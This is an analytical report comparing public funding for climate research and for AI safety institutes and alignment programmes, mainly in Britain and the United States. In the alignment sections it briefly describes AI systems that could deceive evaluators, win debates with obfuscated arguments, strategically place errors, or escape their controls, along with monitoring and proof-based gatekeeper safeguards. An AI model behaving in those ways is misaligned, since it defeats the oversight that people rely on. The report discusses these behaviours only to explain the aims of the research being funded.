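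Nearly all of the difference comes from NOAA. Less than a tenth of its budget is labelled as global change research, but American climate science depends heavily on the rest. The government compiles a separate total for weather services through the Interagency Council for Advancing Meteorological Services (ICAMS). Adding that total to the climate total could count some programmes twice.

A third method is to count only what climate measurement adds to the cost of a satellite. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cancelling the GeoXO instruments that focus on climate and keeping the rest as a weather mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2025). The saving would have been a fair estimate of that added cost. Congress rejected the proposal and told NOAA to keep the advanced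 imaging and atmospheric sounding it had originally planned.

The neglectedness framework focuses on deliberate spending, which favours the climate-only count. The full count is better for judging what resources climate scientists have, but it is misleading when labelled as climate spending. DSIT's press release for the British plans, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, presents more than £1.4 billion for the Met Office as backing for climate science, although this is the Met Office's entire allocation for four years and includes weather forecasting.

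### Proposed cuts in the United States

The Trump administration has twice asked Congress to cut climate science by half or more. Its 2025 proposals for fiscal year 2026 would have cut NASA's Earth science budget by more than half. They would also have ended what the administration called "climate-dominated research, data, and grant programs" at NOAA and abolished the agency's research office. Some of the office's programmes would have moved to the weather and ocean services, while its climate programmes would have ended.

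Congress rejected most of this request in the January 2026 act that also set the energy budgets. The House passed the act 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The administration then made nearly the same request for 2027.

| $ million | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | House committee, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
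| NASA Earth science | 1,036 | 2,153 | 1,021 | 1,325 |
| NOAA research office | 0 | 634 | 0 | 620 |
| NOAA satellites | – | 1,666 | 1,576 | 1,756 |
| NOAA, total | 4,515 | 6,171 | 4,541 | 5,851 |
| National Science Foundation, all subjects | 3,903 | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 |

The 2027 request would cut funding for NOAA's satellites by 5% and eliminate funding for its research office. The government would still pay to collect most of the data, but would cut funding for the people who analyse it.

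The act for 2026 cut NASA's Earth science funding by 2% from the previous year. It protected the Department of Energy's Earth and environmental research, according to the American Geophysical Union's *Science Funding for FY26 Secured* (2026). NOAA's research office got nearly 10% less than its estimated funding for 2025, while the weather service got 8% more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Part of the research office's loss is only a transfer, because Congress had agreed to move some research programmes to the weather service.

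The agencies can also do less than their enacted budgets suggest. The administration reduced NOAA's staff in 2025 and proposed eliminating another 2,456 positions. It also paused payments from two large spending laws, passed in 2021 and 2022, and Congress later took back the money from the 2022 law that NOAA had not yet committed. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that NOAA would lose $384 million, more than half of its research office's annual budget. The Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive account of which projects stopped.

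Congress has until December 11 to agree on the 2027 budget (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate's draft, published on November 12, 2026, would give NASA's science programmes $7.43 billion, compared with $6 billion in the House bill and $3.9 billion in the budget request (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The draft again rejects abolishing NOAA's research office (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*).

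The House committee's proposal of $1,325 million for NASA Earth science is a poor guide to what Congress will enact. The committee proposed the same amount for 2026, and Congress enacted $828 million more. That total was within 1% of the Senate committee's proposal.

### Research on how societies cut emissions

Most of the money in these budgets goes to physical science. In *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), Overland and Sovacool asked how much goes to the social science of mitigation, which studies how to get people, companies and governments to cut emissions.

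Climate research received an estimated 2.4% to 4.6% of the grant money that 333 funders in 37 countries awarded from 1990 to 2018. The range comes from searching the titles and summaries of 4.3 million grants in Dimensions, a commercial database, once for 9 keywords such as "global warming" and once for 89. The short list misses relevant grants and the long one catches irrelevant ones, so the two searches give a lower and an upper estimate.

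At the midpoint of the two searches, the natural and technical sciences received $40 billion of this and the social sciences and humanities $4.6 billion. Much of the social science dealt with topics other than mitigation, such as adaptation, disaster recovery or the effects of past climates on ancient civilisations. Overland and Sovacool therefore assessed each grant in a random sample of 1,500 social science grants. They concluded that the social science of mitigation had received $393 million, which they give as 5.21% of climate research funding and 0.12% of all research funding.

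The paper's figures for the social science of mitigation are inconsistent. $393 million is 0.9% of the paper's $44.6 billion total for climate research and about 0.03% of all the grant money. The two published percentages agree with each other, since 5.21% of the lower estimate for climate research is 0.12% of all grants, but they imply a sum of around $1.6 billion. Perhaps $393 million is the amount in the sample of 1,500 grants before scaling up, although the paper doesn't say so. The widely quoted 0.12% is therefore less certain than it looks, but the social science of mitigation got a small share either way, somewhere between 1% and 5% of climate research grants.

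The data cover only grants that researchers compete for, a larger limitation that Overland and Sovacool acknowledge. In China, France and Germany, much research money reaches universities and institutes as general funding, which is hard to assign to a topic. Agency budgets for satellites are also mostly missing. The study's $44.6 billion averages $1.5 billion a year for the whole world, while the American programme alone reported $2.3 billion for 2000, in 2023 prices.

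Because the paper's dataset leaves out most of the satellites, it can't settle whether natural science is inherently more expensive than social science. Overland and Sovacool doubt that it is, because the social science projects in their data were slightly larger on average.

Other researchers have questioned whether social science is neglected. Sovacool and colleagues cite work by Callaghan and others, who sorted more than 400,000 climate publications by topic and compared them with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Social science was over-represented in the reports, and agriculture and engineering were under-represented. This is evidence about which papers the panel cites, so it doesn't contradict a finding about grants, but it does show that a field with a small budget can still have influence.

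Another criticism, made by Cooper after reviewing leading energy journals, is that many social science papers used methods poorly suited to energy analysis. Overland and Sovacool partly agree. They cite a review of 4,444 energy studies in which 29% had no research design, and they want better training in methods as well as more money.

Communication studies and economics were among the disciplines that benefited most in the 2022 dataset of 1,000 projects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field is severely underfunded. But the dataset covers only councils that publish in English and researchers who replied to emails, so it is weak evidence about global spending. It also includes work on adaptation, the best-funded area in the sample, which Overland and Sovacool deliberately excluded from their $393 million.

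## How much do governments spend on AI safety institutes?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest known budget of its kind, at £66 million ($88 million) in 2025/26 and £60 million in 2026/27. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. The American, Canadian and Singaporean institutes and the EU's AI Office had far smaller launch budgets between 2022 and 2024, probably $7 million to $10 million a year each, which may have changed a lot since.

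### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI began in April 2023 as a taskforce on frontier (the most advanced) AI models and is now a directorate of DSIT, the science and technology department. It studies what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

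The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, renamed it to reflect its focus on risks "with security implications". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave as examples the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. These all involve people misusing AI, so work on them belongs in the broad count of AI safety spending but not the narrow one. In a written answer about whether AISI would get binding regulatory powers, the minister Lloyd (2025) described its work as scientific research and said it also studies risks from autonomous systems. That work is closer to alignment.

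DSIT plans to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. That is 9% less per year than in 2025/26, and inflation will reduce its value further. At 2% annual inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. A footnote describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", so the plan did not allow for growth, although the models to test were rapidly increasing in number and ability. The £240 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget for those four years.

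The department describes all its figures as a guide. It reserves the right to move money between years and to withdraw it from programmes that underspend or perform poorly, so the amounts in AISI's accounts may differ.

### Why "£100 million until 2030" is wrong

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the European think tank CFG, has a table that lists funding for Britain's AISI as "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030". This figure has caused particular confusion. It could mean £100 million in total (about £17 million a year over the six financial years from 2024/25) or £100 million every year. Neither reading matches DSIT's budget.

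The phrase in the table combines the amount of one British commitment with the end date of another. According to the text of the same overview, Britain had made an initial investment of over £100 million and had separately promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030.

Several other sums for AISI are correct but cover different periods:

| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
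| £100 million | Initial investment, from 2023 |
| £66 million | Budget for 2025/26 |
| £60 million | Planned budget for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| £240 million | The same plan, added up over four years |
| £120 million | Extra money announced in October 2026 |

The £240 million total comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Comparing it with another country's annual budget makes Britain's annual budget look four times too large.

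Comparing totals that cover different numbers of years can reverse a ranking. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (Center for AI Policy, September 2024) said the United States had announced less money than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. That was true of the totals, but Canada had promised 50 million Canadian dollars (about US$36 million) over five years, while the United States had promised at most $10 million for one year. Canada's commitment works out at about $7 million a year, which is less than the American sum. The Center, an advocacy group, also annualised the figures in a second chart and called American funding "middling at best" on that basis.

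### When will AISI get the extra £120 million?

The government's main description of the award does not specify which years the extra money covers. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24, the government promises "an additional £120 million investment" for testing, research and technical standards. The itemised list in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives no period either.

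The annual budget depends heavily on the answer. If the money comes on top of the planned £60 million a year, in equal instalments, the possibilities look like this:

| Length of the award | Extra per year | AISI's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million ($241 million) |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million ($161 million) |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million ($134 million) |
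| Four years | £30 million | £90 million ($120 million) |

Three years is a reasonable guess for the funding period. DSIT's existing plan ends in 2029/30, and the financial year 2026/27 was more than half over when the Chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget on October 28, which leaves three full years. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that another item in the same package, £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, also runs for three years. On this guess, AISI would get £100 million a year until 2030, the same amount as in the mistaken reading of the old figure.

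Whatever period the award covers, it increases the £240 million plan by half. It is also the first clear sign of growth in AISI's budget since DSIT decided to hold it flat.

### The rest of the October package

The £120 million was one item in a much larger package. The Treasury's first announcement came to a little over £600 million, and the Budget four days later added more items and took the total above £700 million, as reported by Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. The items with a fixed sum were:

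| Item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Test advanced models and research their risks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Use AI to detect biological threats |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | Improve disease surveillance and develop medical countermeasures |
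| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |
| Public-service cyber security | 24 | Protect hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Invest in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement contracts | 60 | Buy AI research and products |
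| Local AI partnerships | 30 | Support AI work by regional mayors |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Study AI's effect on the economy |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Train chip designers |
| Prize for public policy | 15 | Reward AI solutions, at first in healthcare |

These add up to £685 million. The government also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Three years of that would bring the total to £715 million, which fits the official figure of "more than £700 million". The National Cyber Security Centre also gets a new centre in Manchester, but Reuters gives no sum for it.

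Only the first two items deal mainly with the safety of AI systems themselves. They come to £160 million, or 23% of the listed money. The last six, worth £206 million, cover industrial policy, economics and public services.

The £319 million in between, for biosecurity and cyber security, is harder to classify. A safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse to help someone make a dangerous pathogen is AI safety by any definition. A laboratory that detects the pathogen early could save just as many lives, but it doesn't make the chatbot any safer, and it would be equally useful against a natural pathogen. The laboratory has AI in its name because its scientists will use AI as a tool. The same goes for the National Cyber Shield, whose £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies.

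The £319 million is better reported beside the broad count than included in it. The best argument for including it is that AI is one reason the government is spending the money. The Treasury's statement presents the biosecurity and cyber items as defences against "biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". But governments were paying for disease surveillance and network security long before they worried about AI, and it's hard to know how much of this work they would have funded anyway. The broad count includes the security of AI systems themselves. Adding the defence of everything else from people who misuse AI would eventually bring in a good part of public health and national security.

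The £40 million agentic unit belongs in the broad count because it deals with AI systems that escape control. It's less clear that it belongs in a research budget. According to Koopman, the unit will develop ways to monitor rogue agents and also respond to incidents, and incident response is an operating cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That maximum is twice the laboratory's public funding, but the credits are private spending. They probably cost the companies less than their face value, because the companies set the prices of their own models, and the laboratory may not use all the credits.

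### The United States

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute when it got its first leaders in February 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its original job was to test models before and after release, research subjects such as model security and deepfake detection, and write standards. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models.

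The US AI Safety Institute's first budget was $10 million for 2024/25. CFG describes this as money the institute received, while the Center for AI Policy describes it as the maximum Congress had authorised. The second description is more cautious, because an agency can spend less than its maximum.

Later sums for CAISI need the same care, because Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation allows an agency to run a programme, often up to a stated amount, and an appropriation provides the money. The 2024 complaint about low funding came up in the House science committee, which can authorise spending but can't appropriate it. Around the same time, a bipartisan group of senators was trying to increase the institute's funding and make it more stable. Such efforts add nothing to a budget until an appropriations act includes them.

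NIST gets its money from the same annual bill as NASA and NOAA. Congress has not yet passed the 2027 bill, so any amount for CAISI in the House or Senate drafts is only a proposal. CAISI's managers have to wait for Congress each year, while Britain's institute has a plan that runs to 2029/30, which makes it easier to hire people for long projects.

At the 2026 exchange rate, AISI's £66 million is nearly nine times CAISI's first budget, even though the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute.

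### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It also draws up codes of practice and evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. Of the bodies CFG examined in 2024, only the AI Office had regulatory powers. Its remit was also the widest, and includes encouraging companies to develop and adopt AI.

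The AI Office started with €46.5 million, about $50 million at the time. The Commission took this from existing budgets, so at least part of it came at the expense of other programmes and was not new public spending. The Commission also did not say how long the money would last. The Center for AI Policy assumed five years for its chart, which gives about $10 million a year. If the money covered only one year, the EU would have been spending about $50 million a year, more than half as much as Britain.

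CFG argues that the office isn't really a safety institute, because the Commission gave it that role only after designing it to carry out the AI Act. CFG's evidence is mostly about hiring. More than 100 days after its launch, the office had neither a chief scientist nor a head of its safety unit. The American institute, on a smaller budget, had appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety within 74 days. CFG was judging the office's first few months, and a regulator that has to follow the Commission's recruitment rules was likely to start slowly. Still, the comparison shows that an institute's budget is a poor measure of how much research it can do.

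### Canada, Singapore, Japan and France

Canada's 2024 federal budget gave the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The US body has the same abbreviation, so a figure for "CAISI" can refer to either country.

Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The centre had received a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars ($37 million) in 2022. It tests AI systems, researches safer ways to design and deploy them, and works on showing people where AI-generated content came from. The grant came two years before governments agreed to form a network of safety institutes, and CFG could not tell how much of it was left, so the figure is a rough guide to what Singapore spends on AI safety and may well be too high.

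Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. It develops methods for testing AI models, studies possible standards, and coordinates with other countries. France's work began with an evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. In 2025 the French government brought Inria, LNE and other public bodies together as a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without creating a new legal entity. CFG listed both countries' funding as "unclear" in 2024.

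### South Korea, India, Australia and China

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a government laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Australia announced one a year later, to assess new AI capabilities and advise ministers and regulators.

India and China chose looser arrangements. The Indian government announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, followed in February. It brings together existing universities and research institutes and represents China in international discussions of AI safety.

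A dedicated budget is a poor measure of spending on a network of this kind. If a university pays a professor's salary and the professor spends half the year testing models for the network, the cost appears in the university's accounts. The same is true of the French institute. Britain put its staff in one directorate with one budget line, so part of its lead over other countries comes from its spending being easier to count.

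### The budgets in dollars per year

| Institute | Announced money | Period | $ million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | 88 |
| Britain, AISI, before the extra money | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 80 |
| Britain, AISI, with the extra money | £360 million | The same four years, if the extra £120 million falls within them | 120 |
| United States, CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2024/25 | 10 |
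| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Not stated; five years assumed | 10 |
| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars | Five years from 2024 | 7 |
| Singapore | 50 million Singapore dollars | From 2022; five years assumed | 7 |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | – | – |
| France | Unclear in 2024 | – | – |

The British amounts use the October 2026 exchange rate from Reuters, and the others use rates from around the time of the announcement.

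With Britain's 2025/26 budget included, the five bodies' budgets total about $120 million a year, nearly three-quarters of it from Britain. This sum mixes years and omits every institute without a figure in the table, so it isn't a world total. The estimate still depends mainly on Britain. Doubling the other four budgets would add $34 million. The extra British money would add about as much to the annual total if it were spread over four years, and far more if the government paid it all in one year.

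### What the money buys

Most of these bodies do some mix of testing, research, standards work and international coordination, and the EU office also regulates. This mix affects comparisons with energy research spending, because the IEA's figures leave out the cost of energy regulators.

Model testing is part inspection and part research, and the research part is still large because there are few established tests. The Center for AI Policy observed that opponents of compulsory testing often call the methods too immature, and that improving those methods was one of the American institute's main jobs. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments and companies agreed to define the point at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Nobody knew how to set such a threshold, so defining it requires research. As the methods become established, more of the testing budget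 will go to routine inspection, even if the staff and the budget line stay the same.

Britain's DSIT lists the whole of AISI's budget in its research and development plans, beside the research councils and the Met Office. This probably overstates AISI's research spending, since some staff time must go on advising ministers and preparing for incidents, but the classification is official and at least consistent.

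Some of the AI Office's work is legal, such as checking whether companies have filed the right documents. This work may do a great deal for safety, and companies have to cooperate with it, whereas AISI can't require them to, but it produces no research. A count of research spending should therefore include only the office's technical evaluation work, for which the €46.5 million launch budget has no separate figure. Leaving the office out altogether would lower the five-body total by less than a tenth if the launch budget covered five years, or by almost a third if it covered only one.

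AISI also awards research grants to outside scientists, so adding those grants to its full budget could count the same pounds twice.

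## How much public money goes to alignment research itself?

Governments probably spend between $25 million and $115 million a year on alignment research. The range is wide because no official body adds up this spending, several programmes mix alignment with other work, and most countries give no separate figure for it.

The two largest known programmes are British. AISI runs the Alignment Project with other funders. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, runs Safeguarded AI. Both programmes have changed course since they began.

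| British programme | Sum | Period | Awards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | From July 2025 | 60 | No similar round likely this year |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | 22 for theory, plus others | Redirected towards secure software |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | From March 2025 | At least 25 if AISI spends it all | – |
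| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | Announced in 2024 | 20 | Closed to new applicants |

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, a week after the White House had called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million.

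Not all of this is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several private funds also contributed, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no amounts for them. The public part is therefore at most £21.4 million and may be much smaller. It comes from AISI, ARIA, the British research funder UKRI, and Canadian and Australian bodies.

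In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round for the summer, but by August UK AISI had dropped the plan. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Awards average about £450,000 and range from £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a grant can combine cash for salaries and research costs, cloud computing credits, and help from alignment experts. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a researcher AISI assigned to them. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, an average award would employ two people for two years and leave £50,000 for everything else. The average award could include less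 than £450,000 in cash if the £27 million includes computing credits.

### From complexity theory to red-teaming

Projects must address one of two problems set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt (control), or how to design systems that don't attempt them (alignment in the strict sense). The call from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2025) lists eleven topics. They range roughly from theoretical topics such as cryptography to experimental ones such as red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system or its safeguards fail.

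Some of the theoretical grants fund complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Many plans for safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* seeks proofs of when this can and can't work. In one such plan, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. But a dishonest debater might build an argument so long and complicated that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the flaw. Because of this "obfuscated arguments problem", UK AISI's alignment team expects that debate in its present form will not reliably produce honest answers.

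Solving that problem would still leave a small error rate. At 0.1%, a system that took a million actions would get about 1,000 of them wrong. Standard learning theory treats such errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to choose to make them when they would do the most damage. The team wants to fund theory that covers this worst case.

The experimental topics include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and test design. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asks for ways to measure AI performance on tasks that human evaluators lack the expertise or time to judge, and for tests that work on models that try to deceive the tester.

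Many projects combine theory and experiment. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to study how training settles on a particular model. Training searches for neural network settings that perform well, and it is hard to predict which settings today's methods will find. Silverstein helped develop a method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

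### Mathematical guarantees for AI

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI to find out whether AI could have the kind of safety guarantee that people expect from nuclear power or passenger aircraft. In the programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that ordinary testing can't provide one. If a model answers 3,000 random questions without a dangerous reply, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of questions like those. But the test provides very little evidence about other kinds of question, which users can always ask.

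Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after it had passed a mathematical check. For a system that balances an electricity grid, the procedure would go like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants build a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are uncertain about.
2. They write down what counts as safe, as a limit on the probability of harm.
3. AI systems train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it stays within the limit under every plausible starting condition.
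4. A simple program checks the proof. If the proof holds, the controller can go into service.

One of Dalrymple's examples of a limit was:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because the checker rejects any bad proof. The weak points are the model and the definition of harm. If the engineers left out a kind of failure that happens on real grids, the grid could still fail despite a valid proof.

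The £59 million was to pay for mathematical tools, machine learning, and trials in real industries. In April 2025 nine teams were working on possible applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was that AI developers and governments would agree to use very powerful AI only inside such safeguards. He thought this plausible if the approach could end the period of greatest danger in under 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

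### How ARIA changed the plan

In late 2025, just before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills the money was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

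The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that a second reason for the change was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cyber security.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offers £20 million for this work. Three to six teams will each get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security-critical software, such as network protection for critical infrastructure, and to prove by machine that it has the security properties they claim. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds for six weeks, a separate team spends a week trying to break the software, and everyone then reviews the results and picks the next target. A typical team has two to four people but can budget up to £200,000 per cycle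 for computing. The longest projects have time for eight cycles, so computing could take £1.6 million, around half of the grant.

ARIA was still accepting proposals in October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had finished by September.

The programme's total budget is still £59 million, but less of it now pays for alignment research. A proven firewall around a power station protects it from human attackers as well as from AI, so even the broad count should exclude it, as it does the National Cyber Shield in the October Budget. The broad count would include a team that secures the software on which AI models run, which ARIA lists among its possible targets. There is a stronger case for including the mathematical tools in the narrow count, because ARIA also wants them to help people supervise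 large numbers of AI agents and check their work.

### Smaller grants and other countries

AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on misuse, the protection of critical systems, and human oversight of AI, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Only the oversight projects clearly belong in the narrow count. The Systemic Safety Grants belong in the broad count. They went to 20 projects that protect markets, hospitals, transport and other systems as they adopt AI, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

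In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving set up a $20 million programme in 2023, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It supports research on designing and testing machine-learning systems so that they stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded defences against inputs that fool AI models, and research on mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. The DARPA work is mostly about the reliability of military systems, so it fits better in the broad count.

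Canada runs a research programme for its safety institute through CIFAR. Horizon Europe funds many projects on trustworthy AI, China's National Natural Science Foundation supports research on explainable AI, and Singapore pays for safety research through its Digital Trust Centre. Some of this work must be alignment research by any definition, but these funders don't report it separately.

### Why there is no official total

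Government research statistics have no category for AI safety. Under international conventions, countries sort research by scientific field and by purpose. Energy is one of the purposes, which is partly why its budgets are much easier to follow. Alignment research is usually counted as computer science, and some of the Alignment Project's grants would appear under mathematics or economics.

The names of programmes are not much help either. "Trustworthy AI" can refer to:

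- **Fairness:** a model for approving loans doesn't disadvantage one ethnic group.
- **Robustness:** a car's camera still recognises a stop sign with a sticker on it.
- **Privacy:** a medical model doesn't reveal the records it learned from.
- **Alignment:** an AI agent does what its user meant, even when it could get a higher score by cheating.

A single call for proposals can cover all four, and the funder may never report how the money was divided. Searching grant titles for keywords would not reveal the split reliably. For climate research, a short and a long keyword list gave totals that differed by a factor of almost two, and "alignment" is a much less distinctive word than "climate" because geneticists and telescope builders also use it.

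Three actual awards show how much depends on the rule for counting:

| Award | Programme | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Alignment Project | Yes | Yes |
| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Safeguarded AI | Debatable | Yes |
| Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems | Safeguarded AI | Only by purpose | Only by purpose |

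The first award is easy to classify because it funds economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember and forget.

The verification project is harder to classify, because a proof that a neural network meets a written requirement could serve alignment or just make an ordinary product more reliable. It belongs in the broad count either way.

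Judging by its title, the project on distributed systems is general computer science. According to the project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA funds it because a gatekeeper needs a mathematical language for describing complicated systems that involve chance. The award therefore counts if spending is classified by purpose, but not if it is classified by subject. Classifying by purpose makes more sense here because the neglectedness framework covers deliberate spending, though it depends on the funder keeping the same purpose, which ARIA has not entirely done.

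### Grants that appear in two budgets

Only the money that other public bodies put into the Alignment Project should be added to AISI's £66 million budget for 2025/26. Adding all three of AISI's grant programmes (£27 million, £5 million and up to £4 million) gives £102 million, but this counts AISI's own share of the grants twice, since AISI presumably pays it out of the £66 million. The total also includes private contributions and adds grants that run for more than a year to a single year's budget.

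Double counting can also occur between countries. The Canadian institute Amii (2026) reported that CIFAR's programme had funded two of its projects as part of the Alignment Project, so adding the Canadian programme to the Alignment Project's £27 million counts those grants twice.

ARIA has its own budget, so Safeguarded AI's funding can be added to AISI's spending. The only likely overlap is ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project, and the size of that contribution is not public.

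UK AISI also does alignment research itself. It has more than 100 technical staff and lists alignment alongside model testing, safeguards and control, but doesn't publish how much it spends on each. A narrow count should include the salaries and computing for its alignment research and leave out the institute's other spending.

### A range for annual spending

The estimate below covers a typical year around 2026. It uses the October exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound and spreads the Alignment Project's funding over two years and Safeguarded AI's over three and a half.

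| $ million per year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, public part | 9 | 14 |
| Safeguarded AI | 15 | 23 |
| AISI's own alignment research | 0 | 20 |
| All other governments | 0 | 57 |
| Total | 24 | 114 |

The low estimate assumes that half of the Alignment Project's £27 million is public. It leaves out ARIA's £20 million for cyber security, the cost of AISI's own researchers, and all spending by other countries. It covers only identifiable programmes, so true spending is almost certainly higher. The estimate falls to $9 million if Safeguarded AI is not counted as alignment research.

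The high estimate counts all Alignment Project funding except OpenAI's contribution as public money, and includes all £59 million of Safeguarded AI funding. It also assumes a quarter of AISI's planned £60 million a year goes to its own alignment research, on top of any grants.

The high estimate is based on the assumption that other governments together spend as much on alignment as Britain does. Of all the assumptions, this one matters most and has the least evidence. It looks generous, since Britain accounts for nearly three-quarters of the institutes' known budgets. But it could still be too low, because even a tiny fraction of the research budget of the United States, the EU or China would exceed the British total.

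Spending could soon fall. Safeguarded AI ends in 2027, and the Alignment Project has no announced second round. The extra £120 million for AISI could more than make up for both, but HM Treasury does not say how much of it will go to alignment.

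## How much of the research do companies pay for?

Companies pay for about three-quarters of the world's energy research. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the equivalent share for AI safety, because the leading developers don't appear to publish what they spend on it. Leaving philanthropy aside, companies probably pay for more than half of alignment research, and possibly nearly all of it.

### Private money in energy research

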